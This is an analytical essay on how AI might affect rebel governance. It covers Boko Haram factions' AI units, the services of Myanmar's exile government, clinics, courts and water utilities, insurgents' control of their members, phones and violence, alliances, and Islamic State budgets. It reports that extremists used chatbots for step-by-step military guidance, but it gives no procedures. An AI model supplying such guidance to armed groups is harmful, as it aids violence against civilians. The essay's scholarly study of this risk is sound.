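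The factions needed experts before they could use a tool that partly replaces experts, and they had to give up men and money to run it. This is an organisational cost, though a small one for an insurgency of this size. Jihadist networks had long sent specialists from one group to another to teach technical skills, and Juelich thinks knowledge of AI now spreads the same way. However, a visiting specialist takes most of his knowledge with him when he leaves, while a unit that has learned to use a model can keep asking it about new problems. In an AFP interview carried in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said the new elements were step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions.

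According to HSToday's summary, the factions have built up staff, devices, payments and access rules around AI, so they would keep the capability if any one member died or defected. For a group that can't replace a dead engineer, this may matter more than the quality of any single answer from the AI.

The fighters still had to develop hands-on skill. One former ISWAP member described a physical technique that they had learned about from AI but had to practise repeatedly before they could use it.

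Nobody knows how much more capable AI made the factions. Juelich did not measure the gain, and she does not claim that AI enabled any attack that Boko Haram could not otherwise have carried out. She relies on the memories of former members, who may exaggerate what their group could do or confuse one year with another. She interviewed them in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Small Wars Journal dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, probably confusing them with the years the members described. Most of the accounts concern those two years, and one member could speak about 2025, so the study mostly covers chatbots that answered one question at a time. A similar unit could hand over whole tasks to the AI agents of late 2026, so the study may understate what such units could do now.

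The study's subject matter is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in rebel governance. The published summaries describe military work, and none mentions a court, school, clinic or tax office that used the tools. This may reflect whom Juelich interviewed, since a field commander may not know what tools a tax clerk uses. The factions do have non-military services, such as a police service in each, though its main role is to keep order within the group, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*.

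Juelich told the Washington Examiner that the members understood AI as a general-purpose technology they could use for any question. A judge or a clinic could therefore send questions to the same unit. If the leaders did reserve their few approved users for the war, they presumably thought expert advice was needed more urgently there than in civil administration.

### Myanmar's online government

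Myanmar's National Unity Government (NUG) has used digital tools for civilian services, and it began with far more professionals than most rebels have. Elected members of parliament and their allies formed it in April 2021, two months after the coup. Thousands of doctors, teachers and officials had walked out of their state jobs in a protest they called the Civil Disobedience Movement, and some of them went to work for the NUG's 17 ministries. The NUG had trouble reaching the public because many of the people it wanted to serve lived in army-controlled cities or in villages that the army could bomb.

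The NUG's online services run on messaging apps, video calls and human staff, but they are still useful evidence about AI because they show what happens when expertise can reach people only through a screen. Kyaw Lwin and Myat Su Thwe describe their methods more fully in a conference version of the research, *Assessing Challenges in the Implementation of Digital Services by the NUG* (2025). They interviewed one or two officials from each of three ministries and two outside technology experts, and surveyed 100 people online. Many of their figures come from the ministries themselves, which have good reason to report success.

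The telemedicine service, Telekyanmar, opened in June 2021 with no budget, using free software and volunteers. Patients book through Facebook and talk to a general clinic on the messaging app Telegram, and the doctor may refer them to one of 25 specialist clinics. The doctors give free advice, write prescriptions that patients fill at a local pharmacy, and follow up. Patients have to get physical examinations and tests near home. The service turns away emergencies, except to advise people who can't reach a clinic in person.

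In three years the online clinic Telekyanmar gave more than 170,000 consultations, or about 155 a day, to people in 321 of Myanmar's 330 townships. Over nearly the same period the NUG's health ministry treated more than 1.1 million outpatients and performed 40,169 operations, using 77 hospitals, 377 clinics and 250 mobile units. The ministry's services reached only 198 townships, but its outpatients outnumbered Telekyanmar's consultations by more than six to one.

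AI could take over much of Telekyanmar's work. One of its doctors says most users want to understand their symptoms and hear what to do about them. If a model read 5,000 tokens and wrote 2,000 in each consultation, 170,000 consultations would cost about $20,000 at the Anthropic prices given earlier. The model could not have performed the 40,169 operations.

Schooling also combines online and in-person teaching. The education ministry oversees 65 online schools, which offer classes from kindergarten to grade 12, while more than 4,000 schools teach in person in areas the army has lost. In 2023, more than 60,000 students took the online school-leaving assessment and more than 50,000 passed, though there were some technical failures and cheating. For the 2024–25 academic year, 17 universities planned to offer 59 degree programmes online.

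An AI tutor could explain a biology lesson or mark an essay, which would ease the load on teachers who work for several schools at once. But many of the schools' problems are more basic. Only 30% of those who teach have a laptop, and most use phones. Each hour of teaching costs about 1,500 kyat (less than a dollar) in mobile data, but at the small volunteer schools this uses up most of the donations and leaves nothing for salaries. The NUG forbids cameras during lessons for security reasons, so teachers can't see whether students are paying attention. Some children attend no school because their parents want them in the online school while their grandparents want them in the army's school.

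The NUG also offers a mobile wallet, NUG Pay, and an online bank, the Spring Development Bank. People can use the wallet to save money, transfer it and make payments in several currencies without going through banks that the army can monitor. The Spring Development Bank handles transfers, fixed deposits, savings in gold and money sent home from abroad. It had 44,000 customers soon after its launch in July 2023, according to Myanmar Now's *NUG-founded bank set to sell shares to meet emergency needs*. bne IntelliNews' *Myanmar's banks buckle under junta rule* gives a figure of 5.2 million for KBZ, the largest private bank in Myanmar. The two figures come from different years, but KBZ has roughly a hundred times as many customers, and about 500 branches. Users of the Spring Development Bank complain of limited ways to withdraw money and of unfamiliar blockchain technology. AI could explain the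 technology to them, but it wouldn't provide branches where they can collect cash.

The army has made all these services harder and more dangerous to use. Internet shutdowns have affected 313 townships. Satellite terminals can get round a shutdown, but they sell for up to $4,500 instead of the official price of $599, and the army has raided offices that use them. The army also used data leaked from one online school to justify arrests. People can be imprisoned for having the NUG's payment app on their phones, as Radio Free Asia reported in *Springing into action*. Planned power cuts in residential areas of Yangon, the largest city, average at least eight hours a day, and places under the NUG and ethnic armed groups have no mains electricity.

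Security concerns and lack of internet access kept people from using the services far more than doubts about the quality of the advice did. Of the reasons that Kyaw Lwin and Myat Su Thwe's respondents gave for not using the services, 47.1% were about security, 44.3% were about lack of internet access, and only 4.3% were about quality. High trust in the services' efficiency was reported by 65.7% of respondents, and high trust in their security by 62.9%. An online survey misses people who are offline and probably attracts supporters of the NUG, and people who have never used a service can't say much about its quality. The percentages also all fit 70 answers, not 100, which would give whole numbers. Still, the gap between 4% and the other two figures is so large that the conclusion probably holds despite these flaws. Better or more plentiful expert advice would not have removed the main obstacles.

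AI might help with some of the smaller obstacles. Myanmar has many languages, and Telekyanmar built a separate app for speakers of Chin languages. AI models can translate, although they tend to do worse in languages with little published text. They could also do some of the software maintenance that the NUG's scattered IT volunteers do in their spare time.

The most useful change could be an open-weight model that runs offline on a laptop. A village nurse could then ask it medical questions during an internet shutdown, which she cannot do with Telekyanmar. A model small enough for an ordinary laptop would give worse answers than the best models, and she would still have to charge the laptop and hide it from soldiers. But she would no longer need a connection, and connectivity was one of the two main obstacles in the survey.

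### A clinic, a court and a water utility

Three common public services need different combinations of inputs. AI can supply most of the inputs in the first row of the table below, but it helps only indirectly with those in the other rows.

| Input | Clinic | Court | Water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | Symptoms, treatments, doses | Laws, past rulings, forms of judgment | Manuals, treatment calculations, repair schedules |
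| Hands-on skill | Examining patients, stitching wounds, delivering babies | Questioning witnesses, inspecting land, calming a feud | Finding leaks, replacing valves, repairing motors |
| Equipment and supplies | Drugs, tests, clean water, refrigeration | A safe place to meet, paper or a computer | Pumps, pipes, chlorine, electricity |
| Authority to decide | Whom to treat first, when to refer or operate | Who wins, and what happens if the loser refuses | Who gets water, who pays, whom to cut off |

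*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence from clinics in a poor country. It covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, see most of the patients. For some clinicians, an AI model checked the notes during each visit and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed the records judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the AI. The share of patients who said they felt better afterwards did not differ clearly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the research.

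These are useful gains, and they came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that only gave advice. But the clinicians were already trained, and they had electronic records, laboratory tests and a stock of drugs. A nurse in a rebel clinic with a phone and no drugs might gain more in diagnosis, because she starts from a lower level and has nobody to ask. She would gain less in treatment, because she can't treat a child's pneumonia if the antibiotics are on the other side of the front line.

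AI could do more of the work of a court than of a clinic or a utility, because a court needs little equipment and much of its work is reading and writing. Nepal's Maoists relied on a legal practitioner to draft their laws. An AI system could write a first draft of a land code in an afternoon, translate it into local languages, and find earlier rulings on similar disputes. It could also compare judgments from twenty village courts and show the leadership which judge always rules for the richer family. However, models sometimes cite rulings that don't exist, and a group with no lawyers may not notice.

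The harder part of a land dispute is often finding out what happened. If two brothers each say that their father promised them the same field, no statute settles it. Someone has to walk the boundary, talk to neighbours who may be afraid of one brother, and decide whom to believe. A model could suggest questions and spot contradictions in the answers, but only if the neighbours talk. Someone both brothers accept as a judge then has to announce the result. If he just reads out what a laptop produced, the loser has an extra reason to reject it. Fighters would still have to enforce the rulings, and better rulings might not make people more loyal to the group.

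A water utility has the least to gain from AI. Its calculations are easy. A plant that treats 1,000 cubic metres of water a day with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre needs 2 kilograms of chlorine a day, and a competent operator knows this without software. AI could help more with faults. A mechanic could photograph a broken pump and describe the noise it made, and the model could work out which part had probably failed and translate the manual. But each plant has its own improvised repairs, and often only the people who made them know where the pipes run. If those people have fled without leaving records, a model can't recover that knowledge.

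Parts and energy are still harder to replace. The Islamic State quickly provided water and electricity in Raqqa, but it had taken over a city that already had pumps, pipes and power lines, and presumably many of the workers who ran them. Myanmar's army has restricted access to fuel in parts of Kachin, Chin, Kayah and Rakhine states. An excellent AI adviser could help an engineer there maintain a pump better and waste less water, but he couldn't run it without fuel or solar panels.

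## Controlling members and holding allies together

A rebel government that has recruited tax collectors, nurses and judges still has to get them to follow orders. Any employer has this agency problem, but most can audit the accounts, sack a dishonest clerk and sue him for the money. A rebel leader in hiding may have no court and nobody to replace the clerk, and any written account he asks for creates evidence for the enemy.

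*Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) gives an example from al-Qaeda in the late 1990s. Its military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, obtained 75,000 rupees for a colleague's family to travel to Egypt. The colleague booked tickets for 40,000, kept the rest and never gave the accountant the voucher. Abu Hafs sent him a letter listing this among six errors. The letter later entered a US Defense Department database of captured papers.

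### Why hidden groups keep records

Disputes within violent underground groups are common. Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by members of such groups, from Russian Marxists of the late nineteenth century to recent Islamists, and 57 described serious agency problems. The Movement of 2 June, a small West German group, robbed several banks in 1975 and then split over how to spend the money. Twenty-five of the memoirs mentioned monitoring that could have helped the authorities catch members, such as the Warsaw Underground's audit department. Such monitoring was probably more common than that, because people who write memoirs for the public tend to leave out the paperwork.

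In November 1986 French police found a large cache of documents belonging to the Basque separatist group ETA in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them for a series of damaging raids. The following year they caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure.

ETA and others kept records anyway because memory alone doesn't solve the agency problem. An operation can fail through bad luck as well as laziness or theft, so a leader can't judge a member without knowing how he has performed over time. The leader also can't easily dismiss a poor performer, since few people are willing to join and every new recruit could be an informer. If the leader is killed, his successor won't know who stole what unless somebody wrote it down.

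Shapiro and Siegel built a game-theoretic model of this problem in which a leader has two middlemen, one better than the other. The leader gives one of them money for an operation, and the middleman decides how much to keep. After a failure, the leader can punish the better middleman by using the worse one for a while. This wastes money, but the threat of it makes the better middleman steal less. The threat works only if both sides remember what happened, so records help. The model also explains why leaders keep employing people they know to be bad.

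An AI system that could tell bad luck from theft would spare the leader some of this waste. But it would have to rely on reports that are often written by the people under suspicion.

The Islamic State of Iraq, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, made its members do a lot of paperwork. Coalition forces captured some of its documents near Sinjar in October 2007, and Shapiro and Siegel analysed 109 of them. Anyone who received money had to sign for it and sign again to show how he had spent it. Reporting also became stricter. A financial report from late 2006 covered about two months and grouped spending under broad headings, while one from early 2007 covered fifteen days and listed every payment. In one memo, the group told local leaders to send all their information to an administrator every week on a flash drive and to keep no copies.

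The leaders knew that records were dangerous, but they were losing support in western Iraq, partly because their own men were looting, and they needed to show residents that they handled money honestly. The papers are not a random sample and may come from unusually bureaucratic officials, but they show that over several months a hunted group chose to increase its paperwork.

Shapiro, in *The terrorist's dilemma*, develops this into a general argument that the tools leaders use to control members create weaknesses that governments can exploit. Marone's (2014) review of the book explains that leaders give up some security to get members to spend money properly and aim violence at the right targets. How much they have to give up depends on how far members' wishes differ from theirs, how selective the violence must be, how unsure members are about what helps the cause, and how hard the government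 is pressing. A group that holds territory is under less pressure than an urban cell. Al-Shabaab, for example, can issue receipt books and audit its collectors because the police rarely reach its checkpoints.

The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, partly avoided the trade-off. Between 1976 and 1979 it moved its military operations into small cells, set up an internal security squad, trained members to resist interrogation and created a separate northern command. It became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to new "organizational technology" and considers such innovations rare. Marone replies that Shapiro should have defined organisational technology and addressed whether it is rare, because the trade-off may be less rigid than his book suggests. AI might be such an innovation.

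### Who joins, and whom they already know

The need for supervision also depends on who joins. In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein compared rebel groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. Leaders can't see how committed a recruit is. A group with minerals, drug money or a foreign sponsor can pay recruits immediately, so it attracts people who want to be paid. A poor group can offer only promises about life after victory, and the people who accept are more willing to wait and to follow rules. Within Peru's Shining Path, the highland base in Ayacucho kept strict discipline, but the branch in the Upper Huallaga valley lived off the coca trade and was much harder to control.

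AI could therefore make the agency problem worse by making a group richer. If better records bring in more tax, the group may attract more recruits who come for the money. AI could help a recruiter check applicants' stories, but it could also help an opportunist write a convincing one.

Paul Staniland argues in *Networks of Rebellion* (2014) that an armed group can absorb a lot of money and stay disciplined if it inherits prewar social networks, such as parties, religious schools and student circles, that connect its organisers both to each other and to villages. Ties among the organisers let them agree on orders, and ties to villages let them see whether people carry those orders out. In Kashmir, Hizbul Mujahideen drew on Jamaat-e-Islami, a religious party with an established organisation, and held together better than the Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front. Pakistan supported both at first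 but soon came to favour Hizbul Mujahideen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the networks.

If Staniland is right, AI should help most where such ties already exist. It can carry messages among fifty organisers who went to the same religious school and remind each of them what the others have promised. It would help fifty strangers much less, because they have no particular reason to believe the messages.

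### Supervision against exposure

A simple made-up model shows how AI could make the trade-off between control and security better or worse. A leader chooses a level of supervision m, from 0 (none) to 1 (a record of everything), to minimise the total loss

L = D(1−m)² + Em²

D is the loss from disobedience if the leader supervises nobody, and E is the loss from exposure if he records everything. The squares mean that the first checks prevent the most theft, and that each additional record is more dangerous than the one before. The leader should add checks until the next one would risk as much as it saves, which happens when 2D(1−m) = 2Em. Solving this gives

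m = D/(D+E) and L = DE/(D+E)

The table starts from D = 60 and E = 40.

| Case | D | E | Best m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 24.0 |
| AI halves the loss from disobedience | 30 | 40 | 0.43 | 17.1 |
| AI halves that loss but doubles exposure | 30 | 80 | 0.27 | 21.8 |
| Only exposure doubles | 60 | 80 | 0.43 | 34.3 |

If AI halves D and doubles exposure (E), the group is still slightly better off than without AI. Exposure would have to triple, to 120, to cancel the gain. But if AI raises exposure without lowering D, the group is much worse off, even though its leader responds by supervising less.

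Groups under heavy pressure gain more from a fall in D. With E at 5, a group that securely holds its territory already supervises nearly everything and loses only 4.6, so halving D reduces its loss by 0.3. A hunted group with E at 200 loses 46.2, and halving D reduces that by about 20. The formula probably overstates this gain because it includes only exposure from supervision, and a laptop or online account can give a hunted group away even if the leader never audits anyone.

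There is little direct evidence that AI would reduce disobedience within rebel groups. The IRA's reorganisation suggests that better methods can improve control, but those methods consisted of people and training. Technology may also increase disobedience, as in Ghana, where giving tax collectors tablets seems to have increased bribe-taking along with revenue. A tool reduces disobedience only if it lets leaders see what their subordinates are doing, and the tablets mainly helped collectors find where people lived.

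There is better evidence that the same technology can both improve control and increase exposure. Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose?* notes that phones can help insurgent leaders keep tabs on their members, but that intercepted calls also helped US forces find Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. AI services that run on a company's servers create a similar risk, because the company can see what users ask. Boko Haram's AI units used such services, and a handful of accounts could reveal a lot because so few people had access.

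E can also rise when only the government has AI. The US database that holds Abu Hafs's letter contained more than a million captured documents when Shapiro and Siegel wrote, and translators had fully translated only about a quarter of them. AI can now translate and cross-reference documents far faster than they could. A signed receipt that might once have gone unread could now lead investigators to the person who signed it. For a group that depends on written records, this may be the most likely of the four cases.

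### Mobile phones in Africa and Iraq

Mobile phones are the closest earlier case with good data. Like AI, they made it easier for members of a group to coordinate and for leaders to check on them. Two large studies of their effect on violence reached opposite results.

In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) expected phones to help rebels. Rebels have a free-rider problem because supporters benefit from victory whether or not they risk fighting for it. Leaders can reduce free riding if they can talk to distant units and find out what they are doing. Phones also help units in different places act at the same time, which matters more in the countryside than in a city, where people can meet.

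They divided Africa into 10,674 squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres and compared phone coverage in 2007 with deadly conflict in 2008. About 37% of the squares had coverage and 3.3% had conflict. They controlled for population, income, mountains, distance from the capital and earlier violence. In an otherwise average square, coverage raised the probability of conflict from about 1% to 1.5%. The estimated increase was one to three percentage points in models that accounted more fully for differences between countries.

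Some of the other results are less convincing. When Pierskalla and Hollenbach allowed for conflict in neighbouring squares, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance in the simpler models, though it remained strong in those that accounted for differences between countries. They also tried to rule out an effect of violence on coverage by using only the part of coverage predicted by a country's regulatory quality. Read in the same way, this method's estimates are 18 and 29 percentage points, which is hard to believe when only 3.3% of squares had any conflict. Well-regulated countries probably differ from others in ways that affect violence directly.

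Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, studied Iraq from 2004 to 2009, using the locations and start dates of 2,416 towers from the country's largest phone company and military reports of 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government forces. The month in which a tower started working depended largely on delays over land titles, permits and other matters that had little to do with the fighting.

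They first compared changes in the number of towers in each district with changes in attacks the following month. In their most demanding model, each extra tower meant 0.188 fewer attacks per 100,000 people. For a district of 327,000 people that gained 1.8 towers, a typical variation, this comes to

0.188 × 3.27 × 1.8 ≈ 1.1 fewer attacks

or about 10% of the monthly average. The effect faded after about two months, and in this model it was only weakly significant, though it pointed the same way in every version.

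They then compared towers that brought coverage to new areas with towers that only added capacity where phones already worked:

effect = (change in attacks around new-coverage towers) − (change in attacks around added-capacity towers)

Attacks dropped only around the towers that brought new coverage, by about 40% of the average there. If the company had just been good at guessing where violence was about to decline, attacks should have dropped around the other towers too.

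Shapiro and Weidmann think attacks fell mainly because of tips from civilians. A phone lets someone report an insurgent from home instead of meeting a soldier in the street. Intercepted calls should help the army across a whole region, because senior insurgents move around, so interception wouldn't explain why attacks fell most near the new towers. The effect was also largest in Sunni areas, where informing had been most dangerous. But the data on tips and intercepts are secret, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

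The studies' findings may differ partly because the African study measures whether a place has any deadly conflict at all, while the Iraqi one counts attacks in a war that had already started. Phones could help rebels start fighting in new places and still reduce the number of attacks where a war is under way.

Reporting bias is another possible reason, because the African data come largely from news reports and journalists are more likely to hear about a killing in a place with phones. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that the effect was weaker far from capitals, whereas reporting bias should have made it stronger there. Shapiro and Weidmann accept that bias is unlikely to account for the whole result, but think the true effect is probably much smaller. Their own data come from soldiers, who could record an attack with or without a phone signal.

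The most interesting explanation is that governments differ in what they can do with a tip. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, model the probability that the government ends up in control of an area as

p = γ(i + e)

Here i is what civilians tell the government, e is what it learns by other means such as intercepts, and γ is its ability to act on information. Suppose e is 0.2 and civilians could supply the other 0.8. For a capable army with γ = 0.9, p is 0.18 if civilians stay silent and 0.90 if they tell everything they know. For a weak army with γ = 0.1, p rises only from 0.02 to 0.10. US forces in Iraq could raid a house soon after a call, which many African governments could not do.

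In Shapiro and Siegel's model, civilians stay silent until rebel violence becomes intolerable, and the rebels stop just short of that point. Phones make informing safer, so civilians will tolerate less violence, and the rebels have to hold back even if few people call. Shapiro and Siegel say the model fits wars against capable governments but not wars in weak states such as the Democratic Republic of Congo.

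Insurgents disagreed about phones. The Taliban ordered companies to switch off their towers at night and destroyed some of them, apparently to stop villagers from calling the army. In Iraq, insurgents attacked water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, and threatened companies for building it too slowly. If Shapiro and Weidmann are right, the Iraqi insurgents misjudged their interests, perhaps because leaders could see how phones helped them but not who was informing on them.

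Bailard (2015) tested the link between phones and conflict by ethnic group instead of by place and found only mixed support for the two mechanisms she examined. So it is still unclear how phones affect rebels. It is even less clear whether phones make members more obedient, because all these studies measure violence, and a group can fight more often while its members steal as much as before.

When a phone network connects rebels to each other, it also lets civilians inform on them to the government. An AI agent that audits a group's accounts on the group's laptop doesn't give civilians a new way to inform, so groups could gain some control over their members without the added risk of informing that phones brought in Iraq. But the agent needs data, and scattered units will usually have to send it by phone or courier.

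### Alliances and broken promises

A leader can punish his own members, but separate groups have no common superior, so an alliance between them lasts only as long as each side prefers it to the alternatives. To form one, groups have to find each other, agree on terms and trust each other to keep them. AI could make it much easier to find partners and agree on terms.

Seb Krier makes the strongest optimistic case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining took little enough effort. Usually it takes too much, because people have to find everyone affected, negotiate and enforce the result. Krier expects personal AI agents to greatly reduce this effort. For example, ten thousand residents near a polluting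 factory could form a coalition and name a common price almost instantly.

The essay is about peaceful societies, but a separatist coalition faces similar tasks. Suppose twelve militias want to run a region together. Their AI agents could list which roads, customs posts and ministries each militia wants, search thousands of possible packages for one that all twelve prefer to fighting alone, and draft the treaty in every language they use. Human negotiators might need months to do this, and the twelve commanders would be an obvious target if they met in person.

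The comparison fails on enforcement. Krier suggests that automated escrow, which holds money until both sides have performed, and reputation systems could enforce many small agreements. But he says a state with courts still has to back the contracts. He also accepts the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody can hold them to it. Rebel allies have this problem with each other, and they have no court above them.

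A made-up example shows why cheaper negotiation may not help allies cooperate. Two groups could jointly capture a customs post worth 100 a year and split the income equally. Negotiating the deal costs each of them 5. Once they hold the post, the stronger group could spend 20 to drive out its partner and keep all the income, which would leave it with 80 instead of 50. The weaker group expects this and refuses to join. If AI reduces the cost of negotiating to zero, each group saves 5, but the stronger group still gains 30 by cheating. The weaker group can safely join only if cheating would cost the stronger group more than 50, for instance because an outside power would punish it or because the partners still need each other against the army.

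Civil wars suggest that this problem is common. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter found that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20% of civil wars did. She argues this is because civil war settlements usually require fighters to disarm, leaving them unable to defend themselves if the other side breaks its word. Such settlements rarely worked unless an outside power guaranteed them. Guarantors may have picked wars that were already close to ending, which would exaggerate their effect, but disarming is clearly risky without protection.

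Fotini Christia found a similar problem among rebels on the same side. Her *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) examines Afghanistan and Bosnia closely and then tests its argument on 53 wars with several warring parties. Groups want to be in the winning coalition, but they also want to share the victory with as few partners as possible, and they fear that a much stronger partner will turn on them afterwards. They therefore change sides when the balance of power changes, then find religious or ethnic reasons to justify it. The Afghan commanders Abdul Rashid Dostum, Ahmad Shah Massoud and Gulbuddin Hekmatyar knew each other well and could easily get in touch, but their alliances still shifted. Dostum helped Massoud's forces take Kabul in 1992, joined Hekmatyar in attacking them in January 1994, and was allied with Massoud again by late 1996, after the Taliban had captured the city.

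AI might make such alliances less stable. A commander with a better estimate of everyone's strength could notice sooner that it was time to switch sides. Easier negotiation also makes an offer less informative. A reader commenting on Krier's essay points out that some transaction costs are useful because people show they are serious by bearing them. For example, a commander shows he is serious when he risks his life by travelling to a rival's base to make an offer, but not when he has an AI agent send twenty drafts overnight at no risk to himself.

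AI could help allied groups detect hidden cheating. If two groups share a checkpoint's income, the kind of audit that exposes a dishonest collector could also expose a dishonest partner before suspicion leads to fighting. The groups could also hold some of the money in escrow until both confirm the figures, but neither measure would stop a partner from openly seizing the checkpoint.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang see more potential for AI to help armed groups. Writing about catastrophic terrorism, they argue that AI could help groups find compatible partners and plan together with less risk of exposure. Iran took four decades to build its network of allied armed groups, and they suggest that AI could shorten such a process by handling routine communication and logistics.

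In the near term, they think AI-enabled coordination is unlikely to lead to more attempted attacks, because distrust, ideology and competition will still keep groups apart. Later, they consider it a "realistic possibility", which on the British intelligence scale they use means a roughly 40 to 50% chance of any increase at all, even a small one. Of the three ways they examine in which conflict and AI could make terrorism worse, they have the least confidence in this one, because they know of no case in which AI enabled armed groups to cooperate in a way that wasn't feasible before. Boko Haram's two factions, for example, remain rivals even though both have AI units.

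Kempkey and colleagues also cite a study of Indonesian militant networks which found that trust in operational leaders mattered more than ideology. They take this to suggest that groups with different beliefs can work together. The finding could equally count against their argument, since personal trust takes time to build and it is not obvious how AI could replace it.

The case that AI would help armed groups cooperate is stronger for limited deals, which groups already make without sharing an ideology. Two militias that swap fuel for safe passage can each check what they are getting at the handover, so easier bargaining could well lead to more such exchanges. A joint government is much harder to form, because each partner has to give up revenue and command for years before it knows whether the others will keep their side of the bargain.

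## Fighters and territory

Cheaper administration saves a group little if administration is a small part of what it spends. The Islamic State's own accounts for Deir az-Zor, an oil-producing province in eastern Syria, offer a rare chance to check. They cover one month, from late December 2014 to late January 2015, when the group held nearly all of the province. Its provincial treasury took in about $8.4 million and spent $5.6 million, divided as follows:

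| Expense | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Fighters' salaries | 43.6% |
| Military bases, including food | 19.8% |
| Services department | 17.7% |
| Police | 10.4% |
| Aid | 5.7% |
| Media | 2.8% |

Fighters and their bases took 63% of the total. Suppose that half of the spending on services and media was clerical, and that AI could remove 80% of that half at almost no cost. The saving would be

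(17.7% + 2.8%) × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8.2%

of all spending, or about $460,000 a month. If the group spent this on more fighters, with the same pay and upkeep as the others, its force would grow by about 13%. That would be useful, but the province already had a surplus of $2.9 million, six times as much. The leadership may have needed the surplus elsewhere. Still, if it wanted more fighters in Deir az-Zor, it could apparently have paid for them without dismissing a single clerk.

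The assumption that half of this work was clerical is generous, because the services department also paid for physical work, including $100,000 for one road project in 2015. Even if all spending on services and media had gone to clerical work, the saving would have been only 16.4%.

However, the accounts leave out part of the civil government. They list no salaries for teachers, because the Islamic State had closed many schools to put teachers through religious instruction, and the Syrian government was still paying them. They also have no separate line for courts or the treasury's own staff. A complete budget would probably show more office work.

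A more serious limitation is that accounts record only what a group pays for. They show no cost for an engineer the group couldn't find, although his absence may leave a power station idle. If AI did some of his work, the benefit would be more electricity, not lower spending. The 8.2% measures possible savings in one province in one month, and the value of expertise the group lacked could be much larger.

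AI might also raise income more than it cuts costs. Taxes brought in 23.7% of the province's revenue, so increasing tax receipts by a quarter would add about $500,000 a month, slightly more than the clerical saving. But confiscation was the largest source, at 44.7%. Officials seized houses, cars, land, sheep and smuggled cigarettes, and most of the money came from the borders, where the group needed armed men to stop people.

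A rougher comparison comes from Hasakah, where the Syrian state is absorbing the Kurdish-led administration that ruled the country's north-east. About 18,000 employees there had gone three to six months without pay by December 2026, according to Hawar News' *نحو 18 ألف موظف في الحسكة بلا رواتب منذ أشهر* (2026). Some 13,000 of them, or 72%, belonged to the internal security forces, while the finance office and the monetary council had about 100 each. Hawar, a Kurdish agency, relied on unnamed insiders, and its list includes some central government staff and omits anyone who had been paid. Even so, it too suggests that the administration had far more security staff than finance staff.

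### How control produces cooperation

Groups spend so much on fighters partly because they need them to control territory. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that people tend to inform for whichever side controls their village, even if they would prefer the other side to win. An army usually can't identify guerrillas without help from their neighbours. But a villager who names a rebel to a passing patrol may be killed that night if the rebels come back, and is much safer if the soldiers stay.

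The information then strengthens the control. A side with informers can punish the particular people who helped its enemy, and everyone else learns that obedience will keep them safe. Without informers, a side often punishes whole villages, so obeying it doesn't keep villagers safe and they have a reason to seek protection from the other side.

Kalyvas concluded that targeted killings should be most common where one side is dominant but its rival still has some access. A ruler with full control has few enemies left to kill, and where control is evenly divided, people are too frightened to inform. He tested this by reconstructing, village by village, the killings that took place during the German occupation of the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, and they mostly fit the pattern. His detailed evidence comes from only one region, though he found similar behaviour in accounts of many other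 civil wars.

An AI system could help a group compare denunciations and notice, for example, that one man has accused three people who owe him money, but it couldn't make denouncing someone safe. Phones made informing safer in Iraq, though a call was useful mainly to the side that could send soldiers to the address the caller gave.

Most theories of rebel governance hold that rebels need to control territory before they can govern. Clinics and courts have to be where civilians can find them, which means the army can find them too. Rebel judges have to be able to enforce their rulings over time. Civilians who live near government offices can also use those instead. Timothy Wickham-Crowley, a sociologist who studied Latin American guerrillas, wrote in 1987 that rebel governors "would be just nosy social workers" without control of the means of violence.

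Some scholars include territorial control in the definition of rebel governance. Florea and Malejacq (2024), in *The Supply and Demand of Rebel Governance*, describe it as the way insurgents organise local affairs in areas they control. This definition is convenient for studying the Islamic State in Raqqa, but it excludes any group that governs in secret, so research that starts from it can't establish whether rebels need territorial control to govern.

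### Governing where the state is stronger

Some groups have governed places where the state was clearly stronger. FRETILIN, which fought for East Timor's independence, lost most of its territory to Indonesia between 1977 and 1979 but kept organising people and settling local disputes. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) administered justice and schooling in cities that the Turkish government controlled.

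Political scientists who compared Ireland, South Africa and Algeria argue that such institutions become possible when the state is unresponsive, meaning its decisions don't match what the rebels' intended supporters want. An unresponsive state can still be strong. Apartheid South Africa had a capable administration that mostly didn't serve the black majority.

An unresponsive state helps rebels in three connected ways. People who can't get a fair hearing in the state's courts will take more risks to use a rebel court. The rebel court can be fairly basic and still be an improvement, which makes it cheaper to run. People who value the court will also help to hide it.

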